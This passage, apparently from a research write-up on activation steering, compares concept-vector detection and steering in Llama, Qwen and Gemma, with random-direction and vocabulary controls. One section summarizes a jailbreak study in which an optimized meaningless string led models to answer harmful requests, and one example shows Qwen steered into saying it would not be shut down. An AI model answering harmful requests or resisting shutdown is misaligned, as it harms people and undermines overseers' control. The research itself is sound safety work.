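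Failed steering doesn't refute a score either. At layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the best detector of truthfulness still had an AUROC of 0.94. Steering with the difference-in-means vector there changed the relative probability of the true answer by only about 1%, compared with nearly 60% at layer 10, and no other direction tested there did much better. The late activation still contains the information, but by then the model may already have used it. A failed test at one layer is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction from that layer onwards, but it isn't evidence about whether the score tracks the meaning of the text.

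The researcher should steer with the same vector used for scoring, and report its AUROC and its steering effect separately. Replacing it with a better steering direction would test a different vector from the one that produced the score.

The evidence covers only two concepts in three models, and the researchers used projections, so they didn't test how well cosine similarity detects either concept. But three models are enough to show that neither kind of success guarantees the other.

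### Why steering needs random directions

Steering can also change a model's output by disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues give an example in their jailbreak study, in which a meaningless string could lead models to answer harmful requests. They picked the five concept vectors whose scores the string shifted most and steered along each, away from the unsafe pole, changing only the activation at the last input token. A separate model rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). As a control, they steered along three random directions at the same strengths.

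| Model | No steering | Concept, 0.25 | Random, 0.25 | Concept, 0.5 | Random, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.215 | 0.482 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.340 | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen3-8B, steering along the concept vectors at strength 0.5 cut the average from 0.527 to 0.079, but steering along random directions cut it to 0.377, a third of that reduction. At strength 0.25, random directions produced only about 14% of the reduction, so the weaker steering gives clearer evidence that these concepts matter. In Gemma, the concept vectors made almost no difference beyond that of random directions, though there was little harm left to reduce.

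Another check is to reverse the sign of the direction. In Qwen3-8B, random directions reduced harm with either sign, to 0.377 and 0.400. The concept vectors reduced it to 0.079 with one sign and raised it slightly, to 0.549, with the other. An effect that depends on the sign is much harder to attribute to general damage.

Random directions probably work here because the attack is fragile. Its tokens were optimized to make the model follow a harmful request, and even a random change to the activation may spoil their effect. Qwen3-8B still gave substantive answers to 99.1% of harmless requests when steered along the concept vectors at strength 0.5, so the steering didn't make it useless in general.

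Stronger interventions do damage the model's answers. In a separate test, Scherbakov and colleagues kept the relative strength at 0.5 but added the vector at every token of the response instead of only once before it. They counted an answer as repetitive if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. When they steered towards the opposite of each concept, 47.0% of Qwen's answers were repetitive, compared with 19.1% of Llama's and 1.9% of Gemma's. In one example, Qwen was steered towards resisting shutdown and replied that it was not going to be shut down, then listed things it did not have, such as feelings, thoughts and opinions, in nearly identical sentences.

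The 47% figure doesn't apply to the jailbreak test, where the researchers intervened at a single token. But it shows why researchers should check the text itself when a harmfulness rating drops, since a reply that has collapsed into repetition will usually be harmless too.

Sadeghi and Becker used a random direction in only one experiment, where it changed the interpretation of a result. They steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions and looked at wrong answers that the models had given inconsistently. Steering with the concept vector turned 44%, 30% and 18% more of these answers into "I don't know" in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect turned only 7%, 9% and 1% more, so most of the effect is specific to the concept vector.

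They also looked at wrong answers where the model had given the correct answer in at least one of five further attempts. Steering with the vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, while steering with random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so this is little evidence that the vector helps a model recall facts. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, the differences could be noise. Most likely, any small change to the activations can change an answer that was nearly tied with another.

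A random vector of equal length may still be too weak a control. Scherbakov and colleagues found that one middle layer of Qwen3-8B cancels more of a small change along random directions than along concept vectors, so the effect of adding a random vector may fade sooner. Matching the two vectors' side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, makes the comparison fairer.

### Steering through vocabulary

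Steering can also appear to succeed because it makes the model use words associated with the concept. If a vector raised the probability of "sorry" and "apologize", a judge might conclude that a reply admits an error even if the model had not represented one.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B for 20 concept pairs. For each concept, they counted how often the model's replies used the 20 words most characteristic of the concept's stories, excluding common words such as "the". A language model also rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

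| Strength | Share of concept-associated words | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.87% | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

A 100-word reply therefore contains about two of these words without steering and four at the highest strength. The share rose for all 20 pairs. It rose by 41% between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, but the steering score hardly changed, so extra vocabulary alone doesn't seem to raise the score. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.36 across pairs between the increase in these words and the steering score. With 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.10 to 0.69, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

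These counts can't show whether vocabulary caused the success. A model that really expresses remorse will output "sorry" more often, so the words should increase in either case. The list also contains only 20 words per concept, and steering could have promoted many others.

In one case, vocabulary was clearly the whole effect. Scherbakov and colleagues tested much stronger interventions on 20 concepts, using prompts in seven languages. At the two highest strengths, only the concept "uses first-person" received any credit for expression, because the replies had degenerated into a repeated "I".

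Whether a vector could succeed just by promoting certain words depends on how the test measures success. In the preference experiment, the model answered "A" or "B". Neither letter is related to bliss or hostility, so a vector that only promoted emotional words couldn't have produced the shift. The truthfulness test has a similar advantage because it compares the probabilities of complete answers. For sentiment, however, Sadeghi and Becker measured the odds of eight positive words such as "great" against eight negative words such as "terrible", so a vector that only promoted positive adjectives would do well.

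For open-ended replies, a researcher could set the probability of the concept's characteristic words to zero during generation and repeat the steering. The controls should be unsteered replies and replies steered along random directions, all under the same ban. If judges still find that the steered replies admit the error, the banned words can't be the reason. If the effect disappears, the vector may have worked through those words, or the ban may have left the model without a natural way to apologize. Rephrasing a few of the replies by hand would help distinguish these explanations.
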